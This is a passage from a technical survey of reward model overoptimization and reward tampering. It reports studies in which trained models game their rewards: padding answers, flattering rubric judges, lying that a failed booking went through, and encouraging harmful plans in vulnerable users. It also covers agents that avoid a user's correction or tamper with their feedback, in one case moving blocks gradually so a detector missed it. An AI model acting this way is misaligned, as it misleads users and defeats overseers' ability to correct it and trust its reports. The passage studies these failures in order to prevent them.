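Roughly, $a$ controls the early rise and $b$ the later fall. Best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = a/2b$ with a gain of $a^2/4b$. The gain falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and its gain returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

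Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it predicted results for up to 60,000. They acknowledge that their reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinite slope. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) still uses that formula to fit results from methods that train no explicit reward model.

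The gold score can fall only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy leaves the region covered by the reward model's training data. With ordinary noise, the gold score would keep rising, as in Kwa and colleagues' result for independent, light-tailed errors. If the noise and the gold score were normally distributed with equal variances, the gold score would gain half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of an error that gets worse. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will lengthen its answers past the point where that helps. They attribute most of $b$ to errors of this kind, although they inferred this from the curves and did not measure it separately.

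KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. When gold scores were plotted against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

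### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Policies could be optimized further against larger proxies before the gain peaked. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ stayed about the same as the proxy's parameter count grew, while $b$ fell smoothly. The peak is sensitive to $b$. If $a$ stays at 1 and $b$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20, and the gain at the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

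More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $a$ and $b$ depend on the amount of data.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* fills this gap for the peak. The argument behind its square-root-of-logarithm rule also ties the number of comparisons to the KL divergence they can support. A policy with a KL limit of $K$ can do about as well as choosing the best of $e^K$ responses. Meanwhile, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so they cannot single out anything better than the best of those. If rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ draws lies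 about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. The resulting bound is

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm on the right, a looser limit brings no further gain, and with a real proxy it risks a decline. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies raising the KL limit by only about 0.7.

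To test the rule, the researchers had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so these data hardly distinguish the two. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

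Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimization. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is weak reassurance, because they tested only two sizes and used models from the GPT-3 generation. The researchers thought these models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

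### What a gold model hides

An experiment that treats a gold model's scores as the truth cannot detect that model's mistakes. If annotators preferred responses that only looked right, the gold model learned the same preference. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand from an early RLHF experiment that learned to appear to grasp a ball, and a gold model trained on the same judgements would have given that behavior a high score.

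A gold model closely related to the proxies can also make a policy look better than it is, because it may share their errors. In the 2022 experiment, all of the reward models had the GPT-3 architecture. If they all overrated long answers, a policy that wrote longer ones would have gained on both scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found evidence of this problem by evaluating the same policies with two models. One was a large reward model trained on the same human preferences as the proxies, and the other was PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those preferences. The evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization.

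### When the true answer is known

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward was a formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was correct. They also logged a true reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for no answer.

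During training, the average proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% (chance) to 7.2%. The average response grew from 107 words to 193, an increase of 1.84 standard deviations and the largest shift in any tracked feature.

Sahoo and Shenk summarize the divergence as a *regret gap*, which is the gain in proxy reward minus the gain in true reward, with true reward multiplied by a factor that puts the two on the same scale. The gap ended at 1.097, so by this measure the policy gained about 1.1 units of proxy reward with no matching gain in true reward. The scaling factor comes from the first tenth of training and wrongly assumes that the two rewards still moved together then. Accuracy on a smaller set of 84 test questions had already dropped from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps. The regret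 gap is therefore good evidence that the rewards diverged, but it doesn't reliably measure how much.

The definition of true reward also makes the result look less severe. A missing answer counts as 0, so the average true reward on the 320 questions fell only from about 0.10 to 0.035, even though accuracy collapsed. Most of the collapse came from missing answers. The share of responses ending with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but that figure is based on about 35 answers.

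The likely cause is that responses were limited to 256 tokens, while the model was prompted to answer at the end and the formula kept rewarding length past that limit. By the second half of training, the average response was 250 tokens, so many were probably cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk cannot say whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, but a rerun with a higher limit would show this.

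Their study covers one model and one training run, and its formula is much cruder than a learned reward model. Accuracy also fell almost from the start, without the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw, because the formula had nothing to do with correctness. A learned reward model usually begins with some connection to what people want, and overoptimization in the strict sense is the loss of that connection during training.

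### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model as the judge, often with a rubric. The judge marks each rubric criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The judge's parameters may stay fixed throughout training, like those of an older reward model.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers trained a policy on a cheap judge's scores and periodically checked it with a judge that cost 20 times as much. The expensive judge's score followed the familiar curve, rising, peaking and then declining while the training score kept improving. The cheap judge also credited the policy with a growing number of criteria it had not met. The researchers argue that a judge that was always too generous by the same amount could not produce this pattern, because it would shift the curve without changing its shape.

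That is right for a constant bias, which favors no response over another, but not for a bias that depends on the response. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus noise plus a bias towards features such as verbosity, flattery and claims in the response about its own merits. It defines reward hacking as optimization that increases the bias while average true quality stagnates or falls. The policy can raise its score by producing more of any feature the judge overrates. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

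The proposed remedies mostly change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* omits a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the criteria the policy is optimized against keep changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training starts. Both methods make it harder for a poor response to satisfy a rubric's literal wording, but neither would do much about a judge that is too lenient regardless of the criterion.

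### What ensembles fix

Several reward models may be harder to exploit together than one alone. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest of the five, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

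With best-of-$n$ sampling, taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalizing their disagreement eliminated overoptimization for up to 12,500 samples per prompt. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. Plain averaging still overoptimized with noisy labels. Under PPO, taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

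Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per size for each task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but their scores diverged once a policy had been optimized, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs therefore worked better. When the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, a mixed ensemble's choices beat the initial policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for single models.

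The policy could exploit even the mixed ensembles, just as it would exploit one model, because all the members rewarded some of the same flaws. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but optimization raised this to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, since a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members all extrapolate in the same mistaken way far from the training data.

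Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. Suppose each of $J$ judges has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the ensemble's average error is then

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If $\rho = 0.5$, five judges reduce the variance to $0.6\,\sigma^2$, and no number of judges can reduce it below $0.5\,\sigma^2$. The expected disagreement, meaning the variance of the scores across the judges, is $\sigma^2\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$. It shrinks as the errors become more alike, so a penalty for disagreement does not penalize an error that all the judges make.

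Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are identical to those that accurate judges would give a better response. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence. A single noisy outside judge isn't enough, because its errors can't be distinguished from errors shared by the whole ensemble. Two outside measures with independent errors would be enough, such as a program that checks answers and a judge from a different model family.

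Forms of averaging that need less compute can help in the meantime. *PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages one reward model's scores over several wordings of the instructions and several passes with random units in its final layers turned off. In a small PPO experiment, the score from a gold model rose and then fell, as usual, when the policy was trained on the ordinary reward model, but rose steadily when it was trained on the averaged one. The reward model and the gold model came from the same model family, though, so this test could not detect errors common to the whole family.

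### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a more accurate reward model can be worse for training a policy, at least within a limited training budget. Overoptimization alone would suggest that greater accuracy is always better. The paper defines accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, which is what most benchmarks measure. A model can rank every pair correctly and still give all the responses nearly the same score.

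In the simplest case, a policy has one adjustable number for each response and turns these numbers into probabilities with a softmax. Raising the number for response $y$ then changes the expected reward at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big).$$

If the responses the policy is likely to give all have similar scores, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. For other responses, $\pi(y)$ is close to zero. Training therefore changes the policy very slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the *reward variance* (the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses) to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The same lower bound applies to the time needed to raise the true reward.

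They also construct two extreme reward models. The first ranks all responses correctly, but a policy trained on it improves arbitrarily slowly. The second ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly but scores one good response much higher than the rest, so the policy learns that response quickly.

For their main experiment, they used a public reward model as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several other reward functions. Some were proxies trained on comparisons of the policy's own responses, and others were proxies trained on comparisons of responses in an existing dataset. Another reward function ranked responses in the same order as the true reward but gave them scores that were closer together. They put all the reward functions on a common scale before measuring variance.

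| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True ranking, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions.

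A reward model isn't dangerous just because a policy learns slowly from it. Over longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxy reward models and could begin to fall, and policies trained with more accurate reward models generally reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. In best-of-$n$ sampling, where only the ranking counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

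The result weakens the argument that separate reward models are useful because engineers can reuse them when they replace the policy. Reward variance depends on which responses the policy tends to give, so a reward model may score one policy's good and bad responses very differently but give another's nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models with several policies and found that the best reward model depended on the policy. A benchmark that ranks reward models without considering the policy can't predict these differences.

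### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

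OpenAI's fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

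The case fits part of the diagnosis of overoptimization. The reward was a proxy for users' interests but diverged from them, and training moved the model towards behaviour that earned high reward. OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly repeated the signal used in training. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

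OpenAI's account does not establish that overoptimization occurred, meaning that true reward rose and then fell while a fixed reward model's score kept climbing. OpenAI changed the reward itself, and the model may have become more sycophantic from the first step of training, just as accuracy fell early in the legal study. In that case, stopping sooner would have reduced the damage, but there would have been no earlier peak to return to. OpenAI also changed several other things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. Settling the question would require sycophancy scores and reward from successive stages of training. OpenAI did not publish these data, and its deployment checks did not yet include a test for sycophancy.

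## Can a policy steer what its reward model learns?

The thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update came from people who had just been talking to a model. A model can get more of these ratings by giving better answers or by changing the mood or beliefs of the people who rate it. If the ratings are used to train the next reward model, the policy has influenced its own training objective.

A learner that follows the rules of probability can't do this on purpose. Suppose an assistant thinks it 70% likely that a user wants a short report and 30% likely that they want a long one. It decides to ask. People who want a short report answer "short" 90% of the time, and people who want a long one answer "short" 20% of the time. The assistant will hear "short" with probability 0.69, and its estimate will then rise to about 91%. Otherwise the estimate will fall to about 23%. Weighted by their probabilities,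 the two results average exactly 70%. In general, for an action $a$, an observation $o$ and a candidate reward $R$,

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,P(R \mid o, a) \;=\; P(R \mid a) \;=\; P(R).$$

The first equality is the law of total probability. The second requires that the action does not change which reward is the true one. The assistant can pick a question it will learn more from, but it cannot expect any question to push its estimate towards "short". If it did expect that, it should have raised the estimate already.

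This guarantee covers learners that treat an answer as evidence about a fact. It doesn't cover a system that adopts whatever goal the user states, because that system can choose its goal by choosing when and whom to ask.

### Learning a goal or choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and optimizes it in a single run. Let $h_n$ be a complete history, meaning the whole sequence of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process $\rho$ gives each reward function $R$ a probability once the history is complete, so the average reward function after that history is

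$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R.$$

The process is *unriggable* if, starting from any partial history $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\; e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Here $\xi$ is the agent's prior, the probability it initially gives to each possible environment. If some policy changes the sum, the process is *riggable*, and the agent can push its expected goal in a direction it prefers.

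*Uninfluenceable* is a stricter condition. It requires a rule $\eta$ that ties the reward to the environment $\mu$, so that learning about the reward is nothing more than working out which environment the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi).$$

The agent's actions affect what it observes but not which environment it started in. Whatever policy it follows, its expected future beliefs about the environment therefore equal its current beliefs, as they did for the assistant. This makes every uninfluenceable process unriggable.

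Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and yields 10 if the child wants to be a banker. Medicine yields 1 if the child wants to be a doctor. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the child already knows:

- If the parents are sure to agree but the child doesn't know on what, the process is uninfluenceable. Either parent reveals the same fact.
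- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since both offer even odds. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career.
- If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.

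Now suppose that in the riggable case, asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever its goal turns out to be. Under the banker reward, asking the mother yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields 10. Under the doctor reward, asking the mother yields 0 and asking the father yields 1. Asking the father is better under both rewards. But the child compares the 9 it would get under the banker reward after asking the mother with the 1 it would get under the doctor reward after asking the father. So it asks the mother and loses a point under either reward.

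Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent optimizing an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every reward function it might learn. They also prove that for any riggable process, one can reassign the reward functions, while preserving weighted averages, so that the optimal agent chooses such a policy.

An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays in a chess game, and the agent normally gets a reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward is for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to reverse the rule and lose.

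A theorem in the same paper shows that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. But an uninfluenceable process can still give an agent bad goals if the rule that connects environments to rewards is bad. For the parents who answer independently, the counterpart assigns 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward to the environment in which both would answer "banker", a goal nobody had proposed. The theorem also applies to the chess agent, which still loses deliberately under the new description.

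### Three ways to go wrong in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested trained agents on the child's problem, set on a grid of twelve squares. The agent can walk to the money, to a stethoscope or to either parent, and it loses 0.1 reward per step. Until it asks a parent, its reward is an even mix of the banker and doctor rewards. The researchers took the mother's answer as the true reward. One agent adopts the first answer it gets. The other, a *counterfactual* agent, optimizes the reward it would have learned by going to the mother, whether or not it goes. Both were trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

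| What the agent knows beforehand | What the answer-adopting agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Counterfactual agent's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
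| The parents agree, but on what is unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows that the mother will say "banker", it has nothing to learn from her. It still walks over to her, losing 0.4 in reward on the detour, because it gets the full banker reward only if it hears her answer.

Refusing to ask is more serious. The agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it hears them, half of its reward still comes from banking. It therefore expects a reward of 4.9 from the money if it doesn't ask, and less than 1 if it does. Asking only the nearer parent looks like ordinary efficiency, but half the time the parents disagree and the agent pursues the wrong career.

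"True" here depends on the researchers' decision to trust the mother, and we can learn about incentives from a grid this small, but not about what large models will discover. The failures still matter for deciding whether to merge the two stages of training, because each comes from an agent that acts while its goal is not yet settled. Freezing the reward function beforehand prevents all of them, though the frozen goal may be wrong.

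### When the policy's outputs become the next round's data

Developers who keep collecting feedback reopen the possibility of steering. The policy's responses determine what people compare, and they may also change the people.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrate the effect on the data in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned an open 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it gave either good answers that mentioned "AI" or poor answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two responses were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" in 79% of pairs. But because the better answers mentioned "AI", the preferred response contained the word and the rejected one did not in 41% of the comparisons. The reverse happened in 0.12%.

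A reward model trained on these comparisons preferred the keyword "AI" in 77% of similar pairs. After optimization with PPO, the share of responses containing the keyword rose from 19% to nearly 100%. Freezing the reward model before optimization does not prevent this, because the initial model has already shaped the comparisons.

Part of the rise would have happened even if the reward model had learned nothing wrong. When Hahm and colleagues used independent reward models that slightly penalized the keyword to select the best of several responses, the keyword still became more common because the better answers contained it. To isolate the effect of the skewed comparisons, they used those comparisons to train reward models for two ordinary models whose quality was not tied to the keyword. The keyword rate still rose, but much less, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

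Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model eventually slowed the spread of the keyword. By the fifth round nearly all the newly added responses contained it, so the new comparisons no longer favoured it. Response quality also improved more slowly. The researchers built the link between quality and keyword themselves, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Their model wasn't pursuing a preferred goal, so the experiment shows that a policy can influence its reward model without any incentive to do so.

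### Changing the people who give the feedback

A stronger incentive appears when training rewards a model for the reactions of the people it talks to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, on ratings from simulated users, with no separate reward model. In each round, another language model played the users and rated their conversations with the model, and the best- and worst-rated conversations served as training examples.

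The starting model behaved well in nearly all the tests. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement. When the booking software failed and the user couldn't see the error, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks, because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

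For the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues then made only some users "gameable", meaning willing to reward harmful advice. When just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but the result held without that hint. Scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely changed, because those tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

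The obvious countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data, even as three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce the harm, though it improved the benchmark scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect.

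All the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that the setting in which people enjoy the harmful action is unrealistic. The rules that produced the ratings also stayed fixed, so the model mostly found flaws in the feedback rather than reshaping anyone's preferences. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. The study therefore gives good evidence that models can learn to exploit vulnerable raters, but weak evidence about slow, long-term influence.

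The incentive also exists with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses users of Meta's chatbot would mark with a heart. Users gave hearts to about one response in a thousand, often as a friendly end to a conversation. In a live test, the policy trained with the greatest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its scores from separate helpfulness and safety reward models fell. Training pushed too far produced repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Retraining on fresh reactions might not correct this, because the extra hearts in the live test were real and the next reward model could learn the same pattern from them.

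*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example those in which Claude confirmed a story of persecution or scripted a personal message word for word. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The ratings don't prove that Claude changed anyone's judgement, because users who want validation may both seek it out and reward it. A reward model fitted to the ratings would favour such conversations either way.

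### Keeping the present goal fixed

One remedy is to evaluate the future by the reward function the agent has now. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this idea under the name *current-reward-function optimization*. They distinguish two forms of tampering with a reward function. An agent can rewrite the function directly, or it can corrupt the feedback that updates it, which they call *feedback tampering*. If $\Theta_t$ denotes the reward function in force at time $t$ and $S_t$ the state of the world, an ordinary agent and a current-reward agent at time $k$ maximize, respectively,

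$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The ordinary agent can raise its total by changing later values of $\Theta$. The current-reward agent gains nothing directly from such a change, because only $\Theta_k$ counts.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the reward function itself. An ordinary agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything. A current-reward agent that plans ahead predicts that it would stop gathering rocks after a correction, so it avoids the user. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function will also govern its later actions, which leaves it no reason to seek or avoid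 a correction. Here, it passes the user, accepts the new reward function and gathers diamonds.

The argument requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the function, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to look more cooperative. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on later settings of the reward function.

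The staged pipeline for language models provides similar protection because, within a round of training, the policy gets no credit for how a response will affect the next reward model. Merging the stages and optimizing ratings across many rounds would remove this protection, so a unified learner needs some other way to avoid the incentive to steer what its reward model learns.

Freezing a goal creates its own problem when people change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The first piece of conspiracy content scores −100 by Bob's original preferences, but each later piece scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximizes Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each moment by his preferences at that time, will convert him if it plans more than two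 steps ahead. Optimizing his initial preferences avoids this. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, the same objective keeps him that way, and even leads him back if he begins to doubt. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob will keep saying he is happy as he is.

A system that looks only one step ahead has no incentive to invest in changing someone, but it also ignores delayed harm. A recommender that considers only the next click will serve clickbait even if this destroys the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of them accepts a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Their examples also show that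 uninfluenceable learning assumes there is a settled fact about what the person wants. If the system's actions help form that preference, someone has to decide which version of the person the system should serve.

### Learning from what would have happened

The counterfactual agent in the grid experiment represents a more general construction. Armstrong and colleagues compare it to an instruction in an envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in the envelope in an hour's time can write the message itself. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone would have written if the agent had never been switched on gains nothing from forging it. Formally, one chooses a default policy $\pi_0$ and defines

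$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi_0, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, not on what the agent does, so the process is uninfluenceable whatever the original $\rho$ was.

The agent must then estimate what people would have said in a situation that never occurred, which can take a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may also ignore a genuine correction if people wouldn't have made it under the default policy. Similarly, Armstrong and colleagues point out that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want full protection against steering therefore have to settle much more in advance and lose some of their ability to fix mistakes later.

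*Direct learning*, like assistance games, treats the true reward as a hidden fact and everything the user does as evidence about it. The agent then gains nothing by tampering with feedback, because it learns nothing from evidence it knows it has corrupted. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for current-reward optimization, the agent's only motive for influencing the user's feedback is to make it more informative. Even that motive could lead to harm, for example if the agent interrogated people by force.

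The weak point of direct learning is its assumption about how what people say relates to what they want. The designer has to supply this relationship because the agent never observes the true reward and so cannot learn it from its own data. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally. That assumption fails for someone the agent has deceived or frightened, and the agent may then misread their feedback or dismiss a valid correction as noise.

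### Judging an action other than the one taken

*Decoupled approval* separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and updates the policy using only the rated action.

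Suppose one action completes the task and deserves a rating of 1, while another, tampering, deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. For a decoupled agent that takes each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions. It receives an average of 6 for working and 5 for tampering, so it learns to work.

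The general proof is almost as short. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the honest rating of the queried action $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. The expected update to the policy is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

The product on the right appears because $c$ depends on the action taken, which is independent of $k$. Its last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always sum to one. Tampering therefore does not affect the average update.

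Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional game in which the agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push these blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
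| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The decoupled agent probably disturbed the blocks by accident, since the agent with secure feedback also disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval alone. Because a supervisor's rating takes long-term consequences into account, the agent looks only one step ahead and has no reason to set up later chances to tamper. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks gradually, which the detector often missed.

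The method depends on a trustworthy supervisor. In the experiment, the ratings came from a network trained separately with access to the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to predict the consequences of actions that nobody carries out. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails for actions that raise only their own rating. A flattering response is a likely example, because the rater has to read it to judge it.

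## Does an agent still ask and defer once its reward is learned separately?

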